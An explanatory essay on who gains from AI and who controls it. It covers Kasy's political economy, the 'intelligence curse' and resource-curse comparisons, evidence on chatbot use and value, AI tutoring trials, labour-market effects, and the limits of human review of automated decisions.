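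A driverless taxi's ability to act without a human matters less than it may seem to, because the car has one job, can do it unsupervised only under certain conditions, and can get help from remote staff when it is stuck. A chatbot that can also send emails and spend money has a much wider range of tasks. Testers cannot list all the ways it might go wrong, and its user may discover a mistake only after the money is spent. People's experience with aircraft and vaccines offers little reassurance about such a system, because neither decides what to do next.

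## Why might people without a say miss out on the gains?

People can gain from technology they don't understand, as they have from vaccines and aircraft, but they may not get much of the gain. There are three arguments that each person's share depends on power. The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy focuses on who chooses an AI system's goals. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson focus on whether workers can bargain, and the essayists Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine focus on whether governments and companies still need people's work. All three arguments could hold even if the public understood AI perfectly.

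### Who picks the objective?

Kasy (2025), in *The Means of Prediction*, defines AI as automated decision-making that makes some measurable reward as large as possible. His argument runs like this:

1. Somebody has to choose each system's objective.
2. People want different things, so any objective makes some of them better off and others worse off.
3. The choice falls to whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI requires. Kasy calls these the means of prediction.
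4. The main conflict over AI is therefore between people, not between people and machines, and the answer is to give those it affects a democratic say in its objectives.

Kasy argues that when AI causes harm, the software is usually doing exactly what its makers wanted, though engineers often treat the harm as a sign that it has failed. For example, a job screen that rejects applicants who probably have children or elderly relatives to look after may well raise the employer's profits, so the employer has no fault to fix.

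Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, expresses the conflict with a standard formula from welfare economics. To judge a change, add up everyone's gain or loss (ΔV), each multiplied by a weight (ω, omega) for how much that person counts:

change in social welfare = ω₁ΔV₁ + ω₂ΔV₂ + … + ωₙΔVₙ

Suppose a delivery company's new scheduling software earns its owner £100 more a day and costs each of ten drivers £8. If every pound counts equally, society gains £20. If a pound matters twice as much to a driver as to the owner, society loses the equivalent of £60 to the owner. Better engineering can't settle how much each person's pound should count, and a company that considers only its own profit ignores the drivers' losses.

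Few organisations can afford to build the largest models. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, cites Google DeepMind researchers on how a language model's errors shrink as developers make it larger and train it on more text. By their estimate, halving the avoidable error requires a model nearly 8 times as large, trained on about 12 times as much text, which takes roughly 90 times as much computing. No university could match OpenAI, which had raised $57.9 billion by February 2026 and spent much of it on computing. But better training methods can reduce these costs, so scale may matter less than Kasy suggests.

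Even a company that owns all of this can't choose any objective it likes, because it still has to make a profit. Kasy acknowledges this and lists people who can threaten those profits, including unions, journalists, judges and consumer groups. Campaigners helped to end Instacart's price test without controlling any of its data or computers.

Democratic control has its own problems. A majority can choose an objective that harms a minority, and elected politicians shared the blame for the Dutch childcare scandal. Kasy wants a say for the people a system affects, which is more specific than a national vote. He suggests randomly chosen panels of citizens, among other arrangements, but offers no detailed plan. The MIT economist Autor (2026) praises the book in a review but notes that Kasy doesn't fully address whether his argument is about AI or about powerful companies in general. If it is about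 powerful companies, older remedies such as competition law and taxation may do as much good as new institutions for AI.

### How much would voters need to understand?

Kasy argues that anyone can understand the basic ideas of AI, and that citizens need to know what objective a system maximises, which data it uses and what decisions it can make. He thinks the mathematics matters much less, because different algorithms for the same prediction problem give roughly the same answers. Autor compares public control of AI to traffic law, since people can vote on who has right of way at a crossing without being car engineers.

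In *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, Tao (2026) objects that people who know a system's objective may still not know what it does. A system that predicts exam results may rely on some hidden stand-in for ability, much as the wolf detector relied on snow. Publishing every number inside the model might not reveal this. So voters could sensibly choose the objective but would need experts to test how the system pursues it. Tao also worries that AI-generated propaganda could distort public debate before people get to decide anything.

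### When output rose and wages did not

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new technology has spread prosperity widely only when workers and citizens had enough power to stand up to employers and rulers. Power matters in their argument because technology can make a country richer without raising wages.

In a competitive labour market, employers pay roughly what one more worker would add, not what the average worker produces. Suppose ten people in a warehouse produce £2,000 of value a day, and an eleventh would add £150. After the owner installs robots, the same ten produce £3,000, but an eleventh would add only £100 because the robots do most of the lifting. Output per worker has risen from £200 to £300, but the wage an employer would offer has fallen from £150 to £100.

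Workers' power can also affect which technology employers buy. Kasy summarises an example from Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress* in which strong unions stop firms from cutting wages or firing people at will, so replacing workers saves less money. Firms then do better to buy machines that make their existing workers more productive, and to train people to use them. But Kasy warns that economists can explain almost any pattern of wages this way after the fact, because technology may either raise or lower the value of an extra worker. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore need historical evidence to support their argument.

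Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best-known case. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by about 46%, but wages adjusted for prices rose by only 12%. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. The rate of profit doubled, and profits took a growing share of national income at the expense of workers and landowners. Wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the mid-nineteenth century. Sixty years is longer than most working lives, so many workers saw little of the gain.

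Economic historians dispute both the figures and the cause. In *Unreal Wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf point out that estimates of workers' yearly incomes usually start from daily wages, although nobody knows how many days a year day labourers worked. They use the pay of workers on yearly contracts instead. A labourer who went from 250 to 300 days of work a year at the same daily wage would earn 20% more but have 50 fewer days off.

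*When Did Growth Begin?* accepts that wages stagnated but attributes this to rapid population growth. If that is right, a vote or a union might have won some workers better terms, but more people would still have been competing for work.

Wages began to catch up decades before Parliament gave most men the vote in 1884, which also fits poorly with Acemoglu and Johnson's argument. Allen explains the catch-up mainly through technology and investment. Workers could also apply pressure through strikes and mass petitions, so the history is compatible with the idea that power helped, but it is much weaker evidence that technology spreads prosperity *only* when workers have power.

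### The intelligence curse

British workers could eventually bargain because employers needed them. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, ask what would happen if that need disappeared. They expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In outline, they argue:

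1. Governments and companies look after ordinary people because people's work brings in taxes and profits, or because people can threaten their hold on power.
2. AGI will do that work better and more cheaply.
3. Governments and companies will then earn nothing by spending money on people's education or wages.
4. They will stop doing so unless something else makes them continue.

If this is right, most people could end up with almost nothing, and not just a small share of a growing total.

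Drago and Laine compare AGI to oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A ruler who can live off oil has little need for educated taxpayers. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

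But such countries vary widely. Drago and Laine quote research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which earned similar amounts per person from natural resources and had each had the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that some autocrats, including Oman's, built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would restrain a ruler with advanced AI, who could spot nearly every threat and put down an uprising with cheap drones.

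Rich democracies also pay for large pensions for people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote. Drago and Laine accept that votes give governments a reason to care about people, so their conclusion depends on democracy weakening once it no longer makes a country richer. They argue that this could happen because freedom and education spread in the industrial age partly because they helped states compete.

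In an online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader called such economic effects weak and slow, and thought people were more likely to lose control through AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. Someone replied on the authors' behalf that coups and lobbying get much easier once the economy no longer needs most people. That seems right, but it makes lost bargaining power one danger among several, not the main cause of the others.

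### How reassuring is Norway?

Norway grew rich from oil and shared the money widely. Its oil fund held over $1.7 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine credit good government, noting that Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. In *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) found a similar pattern across countries. More natural resources raised national income where institutions favoured producers, but lowered it where they favoured people who grab wealth from others.

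*Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes heavy state involvement in Norway's oil production and a tax system that guaranteed the state a large income. PESD, an energy research programme at Stanford, says the politics were messy, but the government could curb the excesses of Statoil, the national oil company, at a few key moments.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money, and treat heavy reliance on taxes from AI companies as a sign that the curse is taking hold. On its own, this would be a poor warning, because countries that rely on one industry to a similar degree can fare very differently. Norway's government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Congo's gets about a third from mining.

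Most rich democracies would already have their institutions in place when AGI arrived, as Norway did when it found oil. But the Norwegian state still needs its people, because most of its revenue comes from the rest of the economy, which runs on their work. Norway's success shows that voters can share a windfall while the economy depends on them, but it doesn't show that they could if the economy no longer did. Norway could also tax its oil because the oil lay in Norwegian waters, whereas most countries have no leading AI company to tax.

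Researchers disagree about how much the comparison proves. Princeton University reports on a model in which dependence on mining or oil weakens public institutions, which then waste more of the wealth. In that model, outcomes like Congo's are much more common than outcomes like Norway's. But *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the research, notes that a handful of studies call the curse an illusion. A critic in the online discussion said that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways to be useful examples.

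### Could competition pass the gains on?

A company can benefit its customers without caring about them. Suppose AI cuts a firm's cost of drafting a will from £200 to £20. A firm with no rivals could keep charging nearly £200. If several firms offer the same service, each can win customers by undercutting the others, until the price is close to £20. Customers then get almost all of the £180 saving, although they had no say in the software and may not know it exists.

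Autor puts this objection to Kasy by asking why AI needs a political theory when breakfast cereal doesn't. People who dislike a cereal can stop buying it.

Part of Kasy's answer is that one person's data affect other people. Suppose a health insurer offers people £20 each for their medical records so that it can predict who will get a costly disease. No single person's records noticeably improve the prediction, so each person does better by taking the £20. Once enough people have done so, the insurer charges everyone at high risk £200 a year more, including those who refused to share anything. A legal right to control one's own data doesn't prevent this. Competition might not either, because an insurer that ignored the prediction would attract the customers who cost the most.

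Competition also works badly when customers can't easily leave. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, even if they dislike how the company treats them. Kasy points out that companies create this obstacle deliberately. Phone companies let their customers call people on other networks, and social networks could do the same. A law requiring this would give users more power even if they didn't understand how the networks rank posts.

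Autor is most persuaded by Kasy's comparison with enclosure, the process by which landowners turned common land into private property. Enclosure raised farm output but impoverished many small farmers. Kasy thinks AI companies are now doing something similar with what people have written, drawn and posted online. The comparison isn't exact, because a novelist still has her book after a company trains a model on it, whereas the farmers lost the use of the land. But she may lose income if the model can write a passable substitute. Competition between AI companies wouldn't help her, since it would only make the substitute cheaper.

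### Could voters tax the winners?

If AI makes a country richer, its government can in principle compensate everyone who loses. Suppose national income is £100 billion, of which workers receive £60 billion and owners £40 billion. AI raises the total to £150 billion but cuts wages to £45 billion. The labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work, falls from 60% to 30%. Owners now get £105 billion, £65 billion more than before. The government could tax £15 billion of that increase and give it to workers, which would restore everything they had lost and still leave owners £50 billion better off.

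It is harder to say whether voters would get such a tax. In an earlier essay, also titled *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago thought that people in healthy democracies could use their votes to escape the problem and that Norway's model might work. In the later version, Drago and Laine are more doubtful. They argue that a country that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income could fall behind countries that didn't. Such competition already limits taxes on companies, but those taxes still supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. International agreements on minimum tax rates could also help, but governments would have to cooperate while competing with each other.

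### Could more people own AI?

People could instead own part of what replaces their work. If Norway's sovereign wealth fund earned 3% a year, it would bring in about $9,000 a year for each Norwegian, whether or not they had a job. Other governments could build up a similar fund by buying shares in AI companies, or give shares directly to their citizens. They would do better to start early, because the shares would cost far more once investors expected the companies to take over most work.

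A company's promise to share its profits later is less secure than owning shares now. OpenAI's original structure was meant to give the world any profits above a certain level. In 2025 Drago and Laine noted that the company was changing this structure to remove limits on the profits it could keep.

Owning a few shares also brings income without much control. Someone with shares in a social media company might receive a dividend from the ranking of posts that makes her angry every morning. She could vote at the annual meeting, but the founders or large investors would usually outvote her.

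### Would open models be enough?

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt it. This weakens the control that Kasy describes. A hospital can adapt an open model to its own objective without paying to train one from scratch, and small firms can use one to undercut larger firms. Drago and Laine want to put AI in the hands of ordinary people, partly to spread power. Autor (2024) argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that AI could extend expertise to more workers, which might raise the value of their work instead of replacing it.

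Access to a model doesn't guarantee an income from it, though. A translator with a free model can work faster, but so can every other translator, and some customers will use the model instead of hiring one. Open models also don't give people any power over how others use them. If a bank uses an open model to score loan applicants, someone it turns down can download the same model, but that won't change the bank's decision.

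### Power over what?

In the 1820s, Britain's handloom weavers knew that power looms were cutting their earnings, but, like most of Robodebt's victims, they couldn't stop it. Most Norwegians probably couldn't explain how an oil rig works, yet they have shared in the oil money for decades. They did need to know that the money existed and roughly where it went in order to hold politicians to account for it.

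People who don't control AI may still benefit from it, because much of what protects them is power of other kinds. Customers can go to a rival, workers can strike, and voters can demand a tax. Those who can't do any of these things have to hope that their interests happen to match those of the people in charge. Many welfare claimants are already close to that position, and if Drago and Laine are right about AGI, most workers could join them.

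## Who has gained from AI so far?

By late 2026 there is evidence about who has gained from AI, as well as theories about who will. Gaining can mean using AI, benefiting from it, earning more because of it, or owning part of a company that profits from it. Someone can do one of these without the others. For example, a student may use a free chatbot every day and learn nothing, and a pensioner who has never used one may make money because her pension fund holds shares in an AI chip maker. Most of the evidence is about chatbots and similar tools that people choose to use, and much less is about feeds, credit scores or job screens.

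### Who uses chatbots?

In Pew's survey of February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots. Use rose with income and fell with age:

| American adults | Share who use chatbots |
|---|---|
| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
| Upper income | 66% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 66% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 61% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% |

Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, while fewer than a third gave not knowing how to use one. Most non-users therefore don't seem to be excluded, though some may lack interest because nobody has shown them what a chatbot could do for them.

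Men and women were about equally likely to use chatbots, but 27% of men used them daily, compared with 20% of women. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular users of its chatbot, Claude, and found that 12% were women. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, which employ 4% of American workers. The respondents may not be typical of Claude's users, but Anthropic's own records also show unequal use. A typical work conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, as one about tasks from the worst-paid third. This gap may narrow, because Claude's newest users bring lower-paid kinds of work to it.

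### Is the gap between countries widening?

Microsoft (2026) estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, from activity on devices that run its software. It adjusts the figures for countries where other companies' devices are more common. The latest figures come from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), which reports that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used such tools in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly a billion people. The "Global North" below is broadly the richer countries:

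| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's share divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the Global North and South has widened in percentage points, as Microsoft reports. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups of countries, so the South has nearly kept pace in proportional growth.

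Internet access explains a good part of the gap. According to THD's *L’IA se répand très vite, mais aggrave le clivage*, 90.1% of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7% in the South. If everyone who uses AI is online, about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South used it in early 2026, a much smaller gap than among the whole population. Language has become less of an obstacle, because on one test in 14 languages the best models now do almost as well in the other languages as in English.

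Anthropic reported in January 2026 that national income per person largely explains which countries use Claude most. Income can't fully explain the use of AI in general, since Microsoft ranked the United States only 21st in early 2026, with 31.3% of working-age people using AI. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%. Pew's figure for the United States is higher, at 49%, probably because Pew asked people whether they ever use chatbots, while Microsoft estimates use during a particular period.

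### What is a free chatbot worth?

Most people pay nothing for a chatbot, so its price is a poor measure of what they get from it. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered 1,908 American users money in March 2026 to go without all such tools for a month. Each user was offered one amount, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share of people who refused each amount to estimate consumer surplus, which is how much users value the tools beyond what they pay.

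The median user wanted about $11 a month to give up chatbots, while the average was $124.50. Multiplying that average by 12 months and 115 million users gives $172 billion a year. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion by July 2026. It rose only because there were more users, as the average value to each user had fallen slightly since March.

The gap between the $11 median and the $124.50 average means that a minority of users get most of the value. About 12% of people refused even $500. If each is counted as valuing chatbots at $500, the most the calculation allows, they contribute $60 of the average, or nearly half. The half of users below the median together contribute less than $6, or under 5%.

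Frequent use was the best predictor of valuing chatbots highly, and people who used them for work also valued them more. Higher earners are more likely to use chatbots, but among people who already use them, income was only weakly linked to how much they valued them, and a college degree had no clear link.

The $172 billion estimate may not accurately measure how much better off people are. The survey question was hypothetical, and people may demand more to give something up in a survey than in real life. The $500 limit, however, may make the estimate too low. People can also misjudge what they get from AI. Participants in Eleftheriou and colleagues' study felt well informed after using a standard chatbot, though they learned less from it than from the other versions.

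A high valuation may also reflect the disadvantage of going without a tool that others use. Suppose every student in a class uses a chatbot to polish essays, and the teacher marks the essays against each other. Each student might want $100 to give up the chatbot for a month, because her marks would fall if the others kept using it. If the whole class gave it up, the ranking might stay much the same. Adding up the $100s would then count a benefit that the class as a whole doesn't get.

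### Are users getting more than the companies?

Collis estimated that consumers received about 93% of the American gains from generative AI in 2024. He valued the tools at $97 billion a year to their users, compared with about $7 billion of revenue. In the same data, 44% of users would have given up the tools for a month for $1. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar pattern for 2025, when consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on generative AI. They also cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators kept only about 3% of what society gained from major new technologies in the late twentieth century.

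This is good evidence that AI companies don't keep all the gains from AI, but revenue is a poor measure of what they gain. It overstates their profit, because running the models costs money. It also leaves out what businesses pay for AI and the value of having millions of regular users whom a company could charge later. OpenAI's investors expect to get back the billions they have put in. If chatbots become more expensive or start recommending whatever pays the most commission, some of what users now gain will go to the companies.

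Even a small share can make a few people very rich. Suppose an invention is worth £100 million, and its ten owners keep 3% while a million users share the rest. Each user gets £97 and each owner gets £300,000.

### What happened when students got AI tutors?

Until now, mostly richer families could buy private tutoring, but AI might give it to everyone. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or none. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains.

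Three other trials, with results published in 2026, tested AI in ordinary teaching. Their effects are measured in standard deviations. An increase of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| Trial | Students | How they used AI | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils, mostly in their teens | In pairs, in lessons their teachers planned | 0.26 |
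| Tennessee | Pupils behind in maths at 18 schools | During practice, when they chose to ask | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| 19 universities | University students | In ways their instructors designed | 0.32 |

The Sierra Leone trial described in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) put Google's tutor into half of pupils' maths lessons for eight weeks. Google ran the trial of its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and administered the tests. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. The range is similarly wide, from 0.06 to 0.59, for *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026). That study mostly used supervised paper exams, in which students could not hand in the AI's work as their own.

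*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints instead of answers, in daily catch-up sessions in Tennessee over two school years. Almost every pupil tried it, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Scores rose about as much as they would have with the same practice software without AI. The whole programme cost roughly $15 per pupil a year, so even a small gain was cheap compared with intensive human tutoring, which often costs several thousand dollars.

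Teachers' involvement is a plausible reason for the different results, though the trials differed in too many ways to confirm it. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the goals, wrote starting questions and led a discussion afterwards, while in Tennessee, pupils had to notice that they were stuck and decide to ask for help. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found the most encouraging results when AI help was part of a routine that required students to master one exercise before moving on, though the gains were only marginally significant.

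AI can also make students learn less. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring avoided the harm. Students didn't need to understand how either version worked, as long as someone had chosen the right one.

### Do the weak or the strong gain more?

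In Sierra Leone, the tutor widened the gap between pupils because those who were already good at maths gained the most. The estimates imply that a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one equally far below average gained about 0.06. Google and Fab AI say this pattern is common in educational technology, and suspect that weaker pupils were held back by lower motivation, weaker reading and less familiarity with computers.

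Some trials find the opposite. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which an AI system suggested replies to human tutors while they taught. The tutors' students' mastery of topics rose by four percentage points, and the least experienced tutors improved most.

One possible explanation for both results is that AI helps novices most when it tells them what an expert would have said, and helps stronger people most when users have to come up with good questions themselves. A new tutor can copy a useful hint, but a pupil who can't say what confuses her gets little from an AI tutor that waits for questions. Two trials are far too few to establish this, and other differences between them could explain the results.

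Even where beginners improve most, they may not earn more. If AI lets a trainee do work that used to require ten years of experience, her employer may raise her pay, or may instead hire more trainees at the old wage and fewer experienced staff.

### Has AI raised pay or cost jobs?

In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that researchers had studied generative AI in customer support, software, law and writing, among other areas. A trial in which a lawyer drafts contracts faster with AI is evidence about productivity, but it doesn't show whether the lawyer, the firm's partners or the clients get the money saved.

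Workers' own reports are encouraging, but they come from people who are enthusiastic about AI. In Anthropic's survey, 86% said AI made them faster, 57% felt it had made their skills more valuable, and only 27% reported saving money on services they would otherwise have bought. These answers are not evidence that anyone's pay rose.

Pay can fall even while AI makes a country richer. Suppose output rises by 10%, from £100 billion to £110 billion, while the labour share falls from 60% to 54%:

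| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | £100 billion | £110 billion | +10% |
| Total pay | £60 billion | £59.4 billion | −1% |
| Income from ownership | £40 billion | £50.6 billion | +26.5% |

If everyone's pay falls by 1%, a woman earning £30,000 loses £300 a year. To make that up from shares or property, she would need to have already been receiving about £1,130 a year from them. Many people own neither. In the United States, the richest tenth of households hold most household-owned shares, so a shift from pay to profits would favour them heavily.

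A fall like this in the official figures would not prove that AI caused it, because recessions, trade and the price of housing also affect the labour share. The labour share could also stay stable while pay changed greatly among workers, for example if junior programmers earned less and senior ones earned more.

Owners can also gain before AI raises profits. A company's share price depends on what investors think it will earn, so early investors and employees with shares can become rich while the company still loses money. They can lose those gains just as quickly if the profits never come.

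Many people expect AI to eliminate jobs, especially for the young. The Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 71% of American adults thought AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. In Anthropic's survey, first-year workers' estimates of the share of their tasks that AI could do were about ten percentage points higher than those of workers with at least 15 years' experience. More than a third of respondents put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job within a year above 60%.

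These forecasts may be wrong. People in the same survey were more worried about others' jobs than their own. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose theirs, and 38% of those gave AI as a reason. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, treat it as an open question whether AI will disrupt work enough to justify new regulation. To find out whether young people have already lost out, economists need to compare hiring and pay in jobs that AI can do with those in similar jobs that it can't. Even then, employers may be cutting back for other reasons, such as high interest rates or having hired too many people a few years earlier.

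### Do only a few people gain?

Many people appear to have gained at least something from AI. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are even roughly right, more than 50 million Americans would turn down $11 to go without chatbots for a month. Pupils in Sierra Leone learned more maths, and people who have never used a chatbot benefit from better hurricane forecasts. But about four in five working-age people worldwide did not use generative AI by mid-2026, and many of those who did would hardly miss it.

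It is harder to say whether a few people get *most* of the gain. Among chatbot users they probably do, since about an eighth of American users account for nearly half of the estimated value. But these people are mainly keen users, and some may be students or carers with little money or power, so their large share doesn't support the idea that the people who control AI keep the gains for themselves.

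Profits and shares would be better evidence for that idea, because they go to owners. Owners' gains are likely to be very concentrated, but nobody yet knows how large they will be compared with users' gains. The two are also hard to add together, because users' $172 billion is an estimate of what a service is worth to people, most of whom never receive any money, while shareholders can spend their gains.

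The estimates also leave out harm from AI that people didn't choose to use. The median American user gains about $138 a year from chatbots. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in that user's credit score, and she pays 5 percentage points more interest on a $10,000 loan, which costs her about $500 in the first year. She would still count as someone who gained from chatbots, although AI as a whole had left her worse off.

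### Do people who understand or control AI gain more?

Nobody seems to have directly measured who has gained from AI so far. The closest evidence is an Anthropic report on Claude use in February 2026, which found that more experienced users took on more valuable tasks and got successful answers more often. They may have learned to use Claude better, or people who got poor results may have given up before becoming experienced. Knowing how to get a good answer from a chatbot is also different from understanding how AI affects one's life.

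Income would also distort a simple comparison between people who understand AI and people who don't. Suppose 50 of 100 people are well off, and AI is worth £20 a month to each of them and £5 to each of the others, whether or not they understand it. If 40 of the well-off people understand AI but only 10 of the others do, the 50 who understand it gain an average of £17 a month and the rest gain £8, even though understanding has no effect. Age, occupation and education could distort the comparison in the same way. Reverse causation could distort it too, because people who already gain a lot from AI have more reason to learn about it.

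Control is even harder to study, because people with more control often have more money, better lawyers or a more senior job. A fair test would randomly give some people a lesson about AI and others real control over it, such as a quick way to correct their credit file, and then compare how much money each group saved or lost. Lenders and benefit agencies could run such trials when they introduce a new right of appeal, by offering it to randomly chosen people a few months before everyone else.

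## Do human reviewers, explanations and appeals give people control?

If a bank refuses a woman a credit card because of a stranger's unpaid loan, she can ask for a human review, an explanation or a new decision. European law provides for some version of all three. How much control she gets depends on whether the reviewer really checks her application, what the explanation leaves out, and whether she appeals.

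### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. A reviewer makes an error of commission if she follows bad advice, for example by refusing a loan over a low score even though the applicant's file shows that the debt isn't theirs. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a problem because the software didn't flag it.

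Experts make these errors too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a review of software that advises doctors, which found that wrong advice led people to make mistakes by following it. This depended partly on how the software presented its advice and how much effort people put into checking it.

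Reviewers can also do harm by overruling software that was right. Suppose a bank's software gets 950 of 1,000 applications right. A reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 mistakes, but she also reverses 2% of the correct decisions, which adds 19 new mistakes. The total falls only from 50 mistakes to 49, yet the bank could truthfully say that a person checked every application and overruled the software 39 times.

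### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably.

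An agency can avoid a rule about "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve whatever the software recommends. These rules also don't cover many of the most controversial systems, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision.

Giving officials discretion doesn't help if they use it badly. Green cites research in which London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, on the other hand, often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same risk score.

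None of the policies precisely defined "meaningful" involvement. They generally called for reviewers to be free to disagree with the algorithm, to understand it and to consider all the relevant information. Green says that officials are often free to disagree already, and that this hasn't usually led to better decisions.

Green also objects that a human reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable. Two American state supreme courts allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges could decide how much weight to give them. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who made the final decision. Green would instead require agencies to show that a system is suitable and that people can oversee it effectively, and then to get public approval before using it.

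This is good reason not to assume that oversight works, but less reason to do without reviewers. Not every override is a mistake, because whether a judge was wrong to detain someone depends partly on how one weighs the defendant's freedom against the risk of another crime. Green also mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

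### Do reviewers do better in their own jobs?

More recent evidence suggests that experiments may exaggerate automation bias. Among the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers have an incentive to finish quickly. These studies asked them to judge things they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

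All four studies that found no automation bias used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Studies that did find it among experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence. This is encouraging, but experience may not protect a loan officer from this bias if she has a long queue and her employer rewards speed.

AI can also help people review other people's claims. In many debt cases, the person being sued never replies, and the court can rule for the creditor by default. Someone should still check the creditor's papers, because the amount may be wrong or the debt too old to enforce. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who did these checks alone with people who had an AI assistant that gave citations.

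The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, and cut the time for each check by more than a quarter. People using it made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. These figures measure how people and the assistant performed together, so they don't show how often people caught the assistant's mistakes. But unlike a right of appeal, such checks could protect debtors who never contest the claim.

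### What a reviewer needs

Good review takes time. An employee who must review 80 applications in a seven-hour day has just over five minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read three months of bank statements. She also needs the authority to disagree with the system. If her manager counts every override as a mistake, she will soon stop overriding the system.

She also needs information that the software didn't have. If she sees only the score and the credit file behind it, she will find the same stranger's loan and reach the same conclusion. She might notice the mistake if she could phone the applicant or see the applicant's own records. According to a whistleblower, Robodebt's staff couldn't make such checks.

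A reviewer's employer can also have her make a decision before she sees the AI's recommendation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely on AI less when they have to decide first. This takes longer because the reviewer has to do the whole task herself.

Finally, the reviewer needs feedback, and lenders rarely find out when they have wrongly refused someone. A bank could mix in some applications whose correct outcome it already knows, then tell reviewers which ones they got wrong. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff check.

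All of this costs money, and a bank that bought the software to save staff time has little reason to spend the savings on careful review unless mistakes cost it more than the reviewers do.

### What a refused borrower learns from an explanation

The most practical kind of explanation tells a person what would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people these "counterfactual" explanations to help them understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Such explanations don't require the company to reveal how its model works.

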